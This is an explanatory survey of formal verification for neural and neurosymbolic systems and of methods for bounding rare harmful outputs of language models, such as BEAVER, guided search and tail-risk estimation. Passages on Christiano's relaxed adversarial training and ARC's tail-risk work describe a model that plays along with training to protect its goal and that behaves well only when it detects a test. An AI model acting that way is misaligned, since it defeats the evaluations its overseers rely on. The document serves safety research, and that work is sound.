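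Suppose the bounds for the two networks are 0.6 to 0.9 for braking, 0.1 to 0.4 for accelerating, 0.3 to 0.4 for a red light and 0.1 to 0.2 for a car in front. The probability of no red light is then 0.6 to 0.7, and the probability of no car in front is 0.8 to 0.9, so their product is 0.48 to 0.63. Multiplying by the range for accelerating gives 0.048 to 0.252, and adding the range for braking gives 0.648 to 1.152. The lower bound is above 0.5, so the verifier certifies the image.

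The upper bound is impossible for a probability. It combines the highest probability of braking with the highest probability of accelerating, although the two always add up to 1. The true range is 0.792 to 0.963. Bounds this loose can prevent the verifier from proving a property that holds. If the probability of braking instead ranges from 0.3 to 0.6, and that of accelerating from 0.4 to 0.7, the lower bound drops to 0.492 and the verifier fails, even though the true minimum is 0.636.

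### Why exact bounds are so hard

The circuit's output changes linearly with each probability when the others are held fixed, so its lowest value occurs when every probability is at either the bottom or the top of its range. With n probabilities there are 2ⁿ such combinations, and in the worst case an exact method has to search all of them. A sum of five digits has ten probabilities per image, or 50 in total, which gives about 10¹⁵ combinations.

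Each combination also requires the probability that the rules hold. Computing this directly from the formula means adding up the probabilities of all the ways to satisfy it, which is #P-hard. Solving a #P problem requires counting the solutions, whereas solving an NP problem requires only deciding whether one exists. Finding exact bounds from the formula is an NP-type search with a #P-type count at every step, so Manginas and colleagues classify it as NP^#P-hard. Compiling the rules into a circuit does the counting once, in advance, but every image still needs its own search.

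The published version of *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) proves that a yes/no version of the problem is NP^PP-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems in the class NP^PP. PP problems involve deciding whether more than half of all possible assignments satisfy a formula.

Compiling large formulas can take too much computation. AIhub's *learning from logical constraints with lower and upper bound arithmetic circuits* (2026) describes partial circuits, which cover only some of the ways to satisfy the rules. Leaving some out can only lower the total probability, so a partial circuit gives a lower bound. If that bound is above 50%, it is enough to certify that the rules hold with a probability above 50%.

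### What the method could verify

Manginas and colleagues tested their method on sums of handwritten digits, using a network that classifies 98% of single digits correctly. The table shows the share of sums they could verify when each pixel could change by up to 0.001. It compares interval bounds throughout with a slower method that uses interval bounds for the network but exact bounds for the rules.

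| Digits in the sum | Interval bounds throughout | Exact bounds for the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.6% | 90.6% |
| 3 | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 4 | 81.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 | 76.7% | 78.3% |

Looser bounds on the rules account for little of the decline. If each digit independently passes with a probability of 95.2%, two digits both pass 90.6% of the time and five all pass 78.2% of the time, almost exactly the result with exact bounds. The exact method quickly becomes impractical. For changes of up to 0.01, it verified no five-digit sums within 72 hours, even though it could use up to 1,024 processor threads, while the interval method used one.

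For the driving system, Manginas and colleagues used 3,143 dashcam frames, keeping only those in which the driver had followed the rule. The two networks were 97.2% and 96.3% accurate on the test frames. The verifier certified 96.8% of these frames for changes of up to 0.00001 per pixel, 82.6% for 0.0001, 6.2% for 0.0005 and none for 0.001. Verification took about a tenth of a second per frame. Because interval bounds are loose, the verifier can fail to certify a frame even when no harmful change exists. The researchers expect improvements from tighter bounds and from training the networks to be easier to verify.

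If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, even a change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of the smallest step in a standard digital image. The region certified around one such image therefore contains no other image in that format.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

Proofs over larger regions would still establish only robustness. The networks' outputs can satisfy the rule and still be wrong about the road, as in the earlier example of the missed red light. Manginas and colleagues trained their networks on labeled symbols, but many neurosymbolic systems learn from the final answers alone because labeling every symbol is expensive. Such a system can learn the wrong symbols without ever giving a wrong answer in training, a problem researchers call a reasoning shortcut.

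*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same (exclusive-or, or XOR). A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets every label right. The error appears when another rule, such as addition, uses the same digits.

| Digits shown | Digits read | True XOR | Computed XOR | True sum | Computed sum |
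|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

A robustness proof for the XOR of two digits can't show whether the network has swapped 0 and 1. If the network gives the two images probabilities p and q of showing a 1, the probability that the digits differ is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. Swapping the labels replaces p with 1 − p and q with 1 − q, which leaves this probability unchanged, so the swapped network has the same robustness certificates for the XOR as the correct one.

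A driving network can confuse pedestrians with red lights without being penalized in training, because the car has to stop for both. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing this network in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road. The confusion also undermines verification, because a proof that the car always stops for "pedestrian" applies to whatever the network's "pedestrian" output detects, which may not be pedestrians.

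A task can have many shortcuts. If a network reads both binary digits together, it can map each of the four pairs to either of the two pairs with the same XOR, so 2⁴ = 16 mappings fit all the labels and 15 of them are wrong. In a driving task with symbols for green lights, red lights and pedestrians, seven of the eight combinations mean "stop". A network that can learn any mapping can assign these seven in 7⁷ = 823,543 ways, all but one of them wrong. This count holds even when the training data include every combination, so more labels for the final answers would not help.

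### Conditions that exclude shortcuts

In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) identified four conditions behind shortcuts, concerning the rules, the combinations in the training data, the quantity that training optimizes, and the mappings the network can learn. Changing any of these can reduce the number of shortcuts.

The simplest remedy is a rule that produces each label from only one combination of inputs. For two binary digits, the label "twice the first digit plus the second" is different for each pair, so the system can get the label right only by reading both digits correctly. But most useful rules discard information. "Stop for a pedestrian or a red light", for example, is useful because it gives the same instruction in different situations.

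Restricting the network can make a less informative rule sufficient. If the same network reads each binary digit separately, the swap is the only shortcut for XOR, and the sum has none. A 2023 theorem by Wang, Tsamoura and Roth covers rules that combine k independent items in this way:

If the rule never gives the same label to k copies of one symbol and k copies of another, a low enough error rate on the labels guarantees a low error rate on the symbols.

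The sum of two digits meets this condition, since 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 differ. XOR doesn't, because both pairs have the label 0. If the network misreads a 0 as a 1 on a share q of all items, then with probability q² both items in a pair are misread zeros, and the computed sum is 2 instead of 0. The same argument applies to misread ones. A label error rate of 1% therefore limits the symbol error rate to √(2 × 0.01), or about 14%. For k items, the limit shrinks only with the k-th root of the label error rate. The number of examples needed for a symbol error rate of ε grows roughly as 1/εᵏ, so halving ε takes about four times as much data for two items and 32 times as much for five.

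The training data also have to contain informative combinations. A network trained only on 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 can get both sums right even if it classifies 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 determines the 5 and then the 3, after which the original sums determine the 4 and the 2.

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) gives a program that checks whether a set of rules permits only the intended assignment of symbols to a network's outputs. The program is sound and complete, but the problem is coNP-complete. Checking that a given wrong assignment satisfies the rules is quick, but proving that no such assignment exists is as hard as proving that a 3-SAT problem has no solution. Checking only that no two symbols can be swapped isn't enough. For example, if the rules require only that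 each of three outputs be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2, then swapping two symbols violates the rules, but shifting all three by one satisfies them.

When the rules don't determine which symbol each output stands for, labeling some of the outputs can. Suppose four outputs stand for 0, 1, 2 and 3 in some order, and the rules require only that the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. Eight assignments fit. Labeling the second output as 1 leaves two, and labeling the first as 0 leaves one. Takemura and colleagues prove that in favorable cases the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible assignments. In the worst case, every ambiguous output needs a label. They assume that each output already corresponds to exactly one symbol, so their proof covers matching outputs to symbols but not whether the network sorts the images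 correctly.

Without such an assumption, excluding every shortcut can require an impractical number of labels. Marconato and colleagues point out that a sufficiently flexible network can fit the labeled combinations of symbols and still misread the others, so every combination may need a label. Twenty yes/no symbols have 1,048,576 combinations. Labeling a few typical examples of each symbol can have the same effect as labeling everything, but only if the network's internal representations of different symbols form separate clusters. In the experiments that Marconato and colleagues review, both methods prevented shortcuts in arithmetic and simple visual puzzles but not in a driving dataset.

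A check that takes less work is to train several networks and compare their symbols. If two of them get all the labels right but disagree about the symbols, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, because they may have learned the same one. One method, called bears, trains 5 to 10 networks to differ as much as possible and averages their outputs, so that users see low confidence in symbols that the labels don't determine.

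### Rules built into the output

Some systems obey a rule by construction. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022) describes an output layer that sets the probability of every forbidden output to zero and rescales the others to add up to 100%. A system with this layer can't produce a forbidden output for any input, whatever its weights and however the data change. This guarantee is stronger than any certificate for a region of inputs, and it requires no verifier.

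Other methods only penalize violations during training. Marconato and colleagues note that these methods give no such guarantee, because a network that never breaks the rule on its training data may still break it on new inputs. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) accordingly places such methods between networks trained without any requirements and networks whose architecture enforces the requirements.

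But an enforced rule may hold for the wrong reason, because the layer can satisfy it by changing the system's description of the situation instead of its action. Suppose a network gives a red light a probability of 60% and accelerating a probability of 70%, independently of each other, and the rule forbids accelerating at a red light. The forbidden combination has a probability of 42%. After the layer removes it and rescales the rest, "red light, brake" has a probability of 31%, "no red light, accelerate" 48%, and "no red light, brake" 21%. The most probable output is now to accelerate because there is no red light, although the network originally gave a red light a probability of 60%.

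The guarantee is most useful when the requirement concerns only the output. For example, if the requirement is that no teacher has two classes at once, a timetable either meets it or doesn't, regardless of how the system produced it. The guarantee is less useful for deciding whether a car should brake, because that also depends on what is in front of the car. It holds whether or not the system has learned a shortcut, so a system that swaps 0 and 1 can pass every consistency check.

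### From pixels to symbols

A proof that a car brakes for real red lights would need a specification that links the symbols to the pixels. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "embedding gap" for the missing link between meaningful objects and the numbers a network receives. According to the paper, a full proof must establish a property of the network as a function of numbers, show that this implies a property of the objects those numbers represent, and then show that the whole program meets its specification. *Vehicle* (2024) presents a language for writing the specification in terms of objects and stating how the program converts them into numbers.

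This works if the conversion is a simple formula. The inputs of a collision-avoidance network are distances, angles and speeds, which the program only has to rescale. For a photograph, the inputs are pixels, and the proof fails at the step from pixels to objects. Text poses a similar problem. *NLP Verification* (2024) warns that a region of numerical codes around one question may also contain the codes of sentences with a different meaning, and a network that is robust throughout the region would then misclassify those sentences.

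Researchers can partly avoid the problem by starting from a known scene and generating its image. *Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a second network, the generator, to produce an image from a description, such as the position of an object. The verifier analyzes both networks together over a range of descriptions. Since each description includes the right answer, a proof can establish correctness and not just robustness. If the proof fails, the verifier can return a description whose generated image causes the error. But the proof covers only generated images, and whether real ones resemble them is a statistical question.

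*Abstract Rendering* (2025) replaces the generating network with a renderer, a program that computes an image from a three-dimensional model of a scene. The model consists of many small colored blobs, which software can reconstruct from photographs. Given a range of camera positions, the method computes bounds on the color of every pixel. A network verifier could use these bounds to prove that a detector finds the traffic light in that model from every position in the range. The proof would apply to the real junction only to the extent that the model is accurate, and it would not cover a different junction or a view blocked by a truck.

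*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) covers a wider range of images but gives a weaker assurance. It lets engineers write specifications in everyday words and connects those words to images using CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image. A proof about "red light" therefore applies to what CLIP matches with those words, and CLIP is itself a learned network that can be wrong.

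The gap was still open in mid-2026, when *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) described verification for robots and vehicles as "fundamentally constrained" by a lack of meaningful abstractions. It recommends separate proofs for perception, planning and control, each with explicit assumptions about the other parts. For example, the planning proof could rely on the assumption that the perception system reports every red light within 50 meters. Engineers can test that assumption on a sample of junctions and bound how often it fails, but they can't yet prove it for every junction.

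## Rare failures of large language models

If a language model gives no harmful answer in a million independent tests, the rule of three puts an upper limit of about three per million on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. A failure rate at that limit would produce about 3,000 failures in a billion uses. Developers would need about three billion tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a billion uses would produce no more than one failure on average.

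These figures assume that real requests come from the same distribution as the test requests, so they don't hold if users choose inputs to cause a failure. Suppose one request in ten billion exposes a serious fault. A million random tests would miss it 99.99% of the time, but a person who finds it can send it repeatedly. Repeating a request also helps an attacker because a language model picks its words at random. If a request leads to a harmful answer 1% of the time, 300 attempts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one. Cryptographic results also show limits on what testing can reveal about deliberately planted faults.

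### Christiano's case for worst-case guarantees

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), argued in posts from 2018 and 2019 that good average performance on the training distribution is not enough for powerful AI systems, because a catastrophic failure could quickly cause irreversible damage. Such a system must therefore never fail too badly, even with a small probability or on new kinds of input.

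In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler explains that Christiano divides the problem of making advanced AI safe into two parts. One is oversight, which is difficult because people often can't tell whether an action was good. The other is avoiding catastrophes, which requires worst-case guarantees when a single decision can do lasting damage. If no single decision can do much harm, developers can correct errors by further training, and only average performance matters.

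Christiano distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign failures, in which it competently pursues a goal that nobody intended. He thought eliminating benign failures in the worst case was neither possible nor necessary, and he hoped that malign failures would be rarer and easier to rule out.

Christiano considered three approaches. The first is adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe and developers train the model on whatever it finds. The search can always miss something. In his example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so a year of searching finds 24 failures and a thousand years finds only 34. The second approach is verification, but he thought the size of the models and the lack of a specification were obstacles. The third is to look inside the model. Training makes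 a model competent only at what the training exercises, so any mechanism that would produce competent harm should already be active during training, where researchers could look for it.

*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes how behavior in training might mislead. A model could learn what its training rewards and do it to keep training from changing its actual goal, then behave differently in use. Much more ordinary problems can also make good test behavior a poor guide. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training at the AI company Anthropic "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape the character of its model Claude often change behavior only in narrow contexts.

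### Adding up the probabilities of answers

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone with access to the model can therefore calculate how likely a particular answer is without waiting for the model to produce it.

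Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, use this to bound the probability that a model's answer to one prompt is acceptable. A fixed program, called an oracle, judges each complete answer. BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers, always extending the most probable unfinished one, and keeps three totals, for answers that the oracle has accepted, answers that it has rejected, and everything still unresolved. The guarantee reads:

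The probability that the model's answer satisfies the oracle is at least the total probability of the accepted answers found so far, and at most 1 minus the total probability of the rejected ones.

Suppose a model starts its answer with "No" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% of the time and something else 10% of the time. After "No" it stops with probability 90%, and the oracle accepts that answer. After "Sure" it gives a private email address and stops with probability 80%, and the oracle rejects that answer. The accepted total is 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% and the rejected total is 0.3 × 0.8 = 24%, so the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 54% and 76%. BEAVER has to run the model once for each unfinished answer it extends, here at the start, after "No", after "Sure" and after each token of the email address. The bounds hold with certainty because BEAVER uses the model's exact probabilities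 instead of estimating them from samples.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method of this kind can resolve all the answers above a given probability in fewer runs. They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights on 300 prompts per task. Most prompts combined a risky request with instructions designed to make the model misbehave. They called a prompt risky if the probability of an unacceptable answer exceeded 10%, and safe otherwise. The table shows how many prompts BEAVER certified as risky or safe, and how many it left undecided.

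| Model | Insecure code (risky / safe / undecided) | Toxic text (risky / safe / undecided) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. For toxic text, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as a method that draws random answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. Drawing random answers takes more computation because the model has to finish each one, and a repeated answer adds no information.

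Wadhwa and colleagues treated their 300 prompts as a random sample so that their results would cover a distribution of prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the privacy task are risky for each of the five models. The paper's introduction gives this figure for all three tasks, but the detailed results support only 27% for insecure code and 14% for toxic text. The rule of three also applies again because the prompts are sampled. If BEAVER had certified all 300 as safe, up to 1% of the other prompts in the distribution could still have been risky.

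BEAVER's bounds cannot yet guarantee that failures are rare. A failure rate of 10% is very high for a widely used model, and to certify a rate below one in a million, BEAVER would have to resolve all but a millionth of the total probability. In the toxicity task, the unresolved share averaged more than 21% for every model. To save time, BEAVER also drops up to 1% of the probability each time it extends an answer. The bounds remain valid because the dropped part counts as unresolved, but they become far too loose to certify a one-in-a-million rate.

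The tests limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens, and longer answers are harder still. If the most likely token at each step has a probability of 95%, the most likely 32-token answer has a probability of about 19%. For 500 tokens, that probability falls to about seven in a trillion, so no practical number of complete answers would have a useful total probability. The method remains useful for long answers only if the oracle can reject them after a few words.

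Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often read this reasoning to judge whether the model is safe. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded the probability of an unacceptable answer after each piece. When the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, the final answer was still certifiably risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other. Lindsey describes a related concern that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading it may reveal less.

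### Proving that a model can fail

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, look only for harmful answers. Their guarantee also concerns one prompt:

The probability of a harmful answer is at least the total probability of the harmful answers found.

This search can prove that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe, because it may have missed something. However, it can use any shortcut without invalidating the bound. Nazeri and colleagues average the model's internal activity over 64 harmful answers and over 64 harmless ones, and use the difference as the harmful direction. They then extend the unfinished answers whose internal activity points most strongly in that direction, weighted by their probability. If the direction is misleading, the search finds less and the lower bound is weaker but still true.

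The experiments used models with up to 14 billion weights. In one, a model with three billion weights received a request for help making an explosive. An ordinary sample of a thousand tokens contained no harmful answers, which gave a lower bound of zero and an upper bound of 5.2% on the probability of one. With the same number of tokens, the guided search proved that this probability was at least 4.25 in ten million. If people sent the request a billion times, the model would give at least 425 harmful answers on average. In another case, the search found an unlikely opening token after which the model usually gave a harmful answer.

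However, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three words. In an experiment about breaking into a neighbor's Wi-Fi, one of the words was the name of a general-purpose networking package, so an answer that condemned hacking but mentioned the package for "network-related tasks" counted as harmful. The bound was correct for this specification, which was a poor definition of harm.

Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. It certified fewer prompts as risky than BEAVER did, and none as safe. A direct comparison on very rare failures would be more informative, since the guided search is meant to find those.

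### Replacing the model with an automaton

Both methods work on one prompt at a time. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes to cover all prompts up to some length by converting the model into a weighted automaton, a finite automaton with a number attached to each transition so it can assign probabilities to strings.

Such an automaton is much easier to check than a neural network. Suppose it has one main state, in which it outputs an ordinary word with probability 90%, ends the text with probability 9.9% and outputs a forbidden word with probability 0.1%. Each ordinary word returns it to the same state, so the probability x that it ever outputs a forbidden word satisfies x = 0.001 + 0.9x. Therefore x is exactly 1% across texts of all lengths.

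To find the automaton, Agarwal and colleagues write down the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending. They prove:

If each part has at most θ symbols and the table has r independent rows, an automaton with r states gives the same output as the model on every string of up to θ symbols.

If the table only approximately has this form, the error grows in proportion to the approximation error. The theory covers single-layer transformers. Nobody has applied it to a real language model, and the size of the table makes this unlikely to change soon. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and parts of at most two tokens, the table has 2.5 billion rows and about six quintillion entries.

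Agarwal and colleagues also describe a statistical test for whether a model's outputs follow the same distribution as a known automaton. It should accept if the distance between the two distributions is less than ε and reject if it is more. The proof doesn't establish this. It relies on a standard test that can only distinguish distances below ε/3 from those above ε. A total distance below ε doesn't imply, as the proof requires, that the distance on short strings is below ε/3, because the whole difference may lie in the short strings. In any case, no fixed number of samples can reliably separate a distance just below ε from one just above it.

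### Shorter proofs from understanding a model

The table is so large because it ignores how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of several numbers, worked out how these transformers did it, and used this understanding to prove lower bounds on their accuracy over all possible inputs.

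With 64 possible numbers and sequences of four, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, inputs. The simplest proof is to run the model on all of them. A shorter proof uses the models' mechanism, which is to pay the most attention to the largest number in the sequence and copy it to the output. The attention each number gets also depends on the last number, so a proof can check all 64³, or 262,144, combinations of a last number, a largest number and a smaller competitor.

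Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and applied them to 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds, but for proofs of the same length, a more accurate account of the mechanism gave a better bound. The main obstacle was the part of each model that no account explained. A proof has to cover the worst case, in which all the unexplained errors add up instead of partly cancelling. If a model's output includes 100 unexplained terms of up to 0.1 each, a proof must allow for a total error of 10, although terms with random signs would usually add up to about 1 or less. These allowances accumulate from layer to layer, as they do with interval bounds.

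A follow-up in December 2024 by some of the same researchers treated a harder component, the layers between attention steps, in small models that do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Such models are still very far from a language model. The necessary understanding may also come slowly, because two leading teams no longer make it their main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their Google DeepMind team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate safety problems. A year later, Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had aimed to understand networks fully and now favors work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months.

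### Estimates without proof

The example with 100 unexplained terms suggests giving up certainty, because if we accept that the errors probably have random signs, we can estimate the total much more closely than a proof can bound it. Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied this idea to failures too rare to find by random sampling.

Wu and Hilton studied transformers with one, two and four layers, and estimated how often random inputs would make a chosen token the model's top choice. They chose tokens for which this probability was between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, and they checked the estimates against about four billion random inputs.

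One group of methods uses importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the rare token and then corrects for how unlikely those inputs are. The other extrapolates from the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, so it doesn't need to find an input that produces the token. Suppose the token appears when a certain score is at least 5.6 standard deviations above its mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, the probability is about one in 100 million. But this estimate is very sensitive to the assumed curve. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than estimated, the token is about 17 times as likely to appear.

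Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. This is a mixed result for the original purpose, because importance sampling works only if the search finds examples of the failure. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why the search may not find any. A deceptive model might recognize nearly every test and behave well in it, but it would probably have some small chance of mistaking a test for real use. Even a rough estimate could distinguish this model from a harmless one if it detected that small probability.

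ARC has since set out a plan to build such an estimator, make it hard for a model to fool, and train the model until its estimated rate of catastrophes is acceptably small. The plan starts from the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that for any network design and any degree of precision, some method based on the network's structure does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that design. The plan needs further steps because trained networks are not random, and because doing only as well as sampling is not enough for events that sampling would never find.

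Nazeri and colleagues list methods for larger models that forecast rare behavior from a sample of prompts, or that use deliberately unsafe versions of a model to find harmful answers more quickly. They point out that all of these methods, like Wu and Hilton's, give estimates with no guarantee of accuracy. An estimate of one failure in a billion may be the best available guide to a model's safety, but no theorem rules out a true rate a thousand times higher.

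### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers of the most powerful systems should nevertheless aim for proofs. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

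For an AI system that controls an insulin pump, the world model would describe how a patient's blood sugar responds to insulin, food and exercise. The specification could require that the chance of dangerously low blood sugar stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to prove that this holds in every situation the world model allows. If a large language model designed a simple controller for the pump, the verifier could check only the controller instead of the whole AI system.

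Critics have attacked all three parts. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) focuses on the world model. A proof about symbols applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe the world correctly. Engineers have good models of some machines, but nobody has a model of the human body that could predict the effect of an arbitrary new molecule. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough.

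Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any model will be incomplete. They propose including the uncertainty in the model, for instance by requiring the guarantee to hold for a range of possible patients. The system could also compare its observations with the model's predictions and switch to a simple backup if they disagree. These measures work for errors that the designers anticipated or that show up in time. If there is a 1% chance both that the truth lies outside the range and that the backup fails to help, a proven risk of one in a million becomes an overall risk of up to about 1%, and a stricter proof would hardly make the system safer.

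As with the problem of red lights, the objection to the specification is that nobody can write down a formula for harm. Supporters reply that a narrower requirement is often enough. For example, a limit on blood sugar is easy to state, and a cautious specification can forbid some harmless actions to exclude the dangerous ones. But this reply suits a system with one task much better than a general assistant. Whether an assistant's answer is harmful depends on who reads it and what they do next, so both the specification and the world model would have to describe people.

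Computational limits constrain the verifier in every method in this section. The best way to deal with them is to check the AI system's output rather than the system itself. This works well when the output is a program but is impossible when it is advice in plain language.

### When AI systems write the proofs

Proofs about programs used to require so much expert labor that few developers attempted them, but this is changing quickly. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models "are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale". Developers don't need to trust the model because a proof checker verifies its proofs, as with the coding agent that wrote Lean proofs about the L* algorithm.

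This answers much of the objection about labor and makes the proposal of Dalrymple and colleagues considerably more realistic for software. It helps less with neural networks. Verifying a network can be as hard as proving that a 3-SAT problem has no solution, and most complexity theorists believe that some of these proofs cannot be short. If they are right, some networks are safe throughout a region but have no safety proof of reasonable length, so even a more capable prover could not find one. Developers would have to train networks that have short safety proofs.

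Faster proofs don't supply the other two parts, the world model and the specification. Dickson expected AI to help little with the main difficulty, the world model, because it is limited mostly by missing data about the world. AI systems can draft both specifications and proofs, but people still have to decide whether a specification states what they need.
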